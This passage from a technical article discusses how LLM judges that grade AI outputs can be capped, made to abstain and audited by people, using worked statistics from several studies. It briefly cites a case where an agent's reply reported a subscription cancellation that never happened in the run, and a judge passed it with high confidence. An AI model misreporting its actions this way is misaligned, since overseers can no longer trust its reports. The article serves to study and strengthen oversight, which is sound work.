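The weights alone wouldn't be safe. Suppose the anaesthetist's list covers nine of the specialist's ten risks, and the missing one is critical. The critical-items measure can be at most 0.40, but with full marks on everything else the total is still 79 out of 100, in the "medium" band. When a major critical item is missing, the design therefore caps the total at 69 and sends the case to a person.

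The cap makes the severity of an error depend on context, which a plain error count can't do. A similar rule would suit fault trees. The cooling tree that omitted the power supply still scored an F1 of 0.89 on cut sets. A cap for any missing single point of failure would have sent it to an engineer.

The paper acknowledges its limits. Some chemotherapy drugs leave patients at risk of lung damage from the high oxygen levels used in anaesthesia. If both the anaesthetist model and the specialist model overlook such a drug in the records, their lists agree and the score is high despite the omission. The same problem occurs when a generated fault tree and its reference omit the same event.

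Clegg and colleagues also found that the judge's prompt didn't specify how much to "penalise" errors, and they argue that ordinary code should do the arithmetic. Their own description shows why, because they call the first measure a Jaccard index, but their example, 8 of 10 specialist risks matched, is recall. If the anaesthetist had listed 12 risks, the Jaccard index would be 8/14, or 0.57, instead of 0.80.

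The paper deliberately reports no error rates, so it makes an argument about design but gives no evidence that the triggers work. A team could test the triggers by planting critical omissions and counting how many reach a reviewer.

### Letting the judge abstain

Another trigger is the judge's own uncertainty. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, let a judge withhold its verdict when it is unsure, and choose the cutoff so that the error rate among the remaining verdicts stays below a limit. The basic method is:

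1. The judge grades a labelled calibration set and records its uncertainty about each verdict.
2. For each possible cutoff, the evaluator counts the accepted verdicts and the errors among them.
3. From these counts, the evaluator calculates an upper 95% confidence bound on the error rate.
4. The evaluator chooses the loosest cutoff whose bound is below the limit.

In the full version, an uncertain judge first searches the web and tries again. The team tested four judges on factual questions. This table shows the share of answers on which one of them, Qwen3-14B, gave a verdict when it graded Qwen3-8B:

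| Limit on errors | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 21% | 2% |
| 10% | 78% | 26% |
| 15% | 98% | 64% |
| 20% | 100% | 86% |

The average error rate stayed within the limit in all 32 combinations of judge, answering model and dataset. It stayed within the limit again three months later on the two datasets the team retested, after many of the search results had changed. But at a 5% limit the judge withheld most of its verdicts. The test left those items out instead of sending them to people, so it doesn't show how much work human review would take. The "correct" labels also came from another language model, which compared each answer with a reference.

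For safety work, the more serious problem is that the limit applies to all errors combined. If 5% of nodes are wrong, a judge that confidently passes every node has a 5% error rate and meets a 10% limit. The limit should apply to the share of passed nodes that are wrong, and it has to be well below the overall share of wrong nodes. Showing that fewer than 0.5% of passed nodes are wrong takes at least 598 labelled passes with no errors.

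Abstention also depends on the judge being unsure when it is wrong. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) found in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* that GPT-4's agreement with people didn't always rise with its estimated confidence. They trained a separate estimator to make higher confidence correspond more reliably to higher agreement. In Mohammadi's test, one reply reported the cancellation of a subscription that appeared nowhere in the run. The step-checking judge passed it with a stated confidence of 0.92, so only a cutoff above 0.92 would have sent that run to a person.

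### Auditing what the judge passed

A random human audit of the passed items is the most direct way to find confident false passes, shared errors and new kinds of mistake, since all three end up among those items. Auditing only the flagged items shows how many flags are correct but doesn't reveal the errors the judge missed.

Netflix audits its judge each week by having people label about 300 explanations, drawn from those that passed at once, those that passed after revision and those that were dropped. At least three people label each explanation, and the majority label is the reference. If the judge falls more than two standard deviations below the average rater on any measure, the team retunes it, and a person must approve the new rubric.

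This band widens when the raters differ. If their catch rates are 0.95, 0.85 and 0.75, the average is 0.85 and the standard deviation is 0.10, so a judge with a catch rate of 0.65, two standard deviations below the average, would not be flagged. Safety work probably needs a fixed minimum catch rate as well.

The judge stayed within the band throughout the five-week live test, which is reassuring but leaves the retuning untested in live use. The reviewers found problems that the agreement figures hadn't shown, such as explanations that met every criterion but still read oddly, so the team revised the guidelines for both the raters and the judge.

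The rarer the errors, the larger an audit has to be to find them. With the judge from the start of this section, 0.55% of passed nodes are wrong. A random audit of 100 passes has a 42% chance of including at least one of them, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 540 passes. If the catch rate fell from 0.90 to 0.50, 2.7% of passes would be wrong, and an audit of 100 would find at least one about 93% of the time. A small regular audit can therefore detect a large drop in the catch rate, but it is too small to confirm that a working judge is accurate enough.
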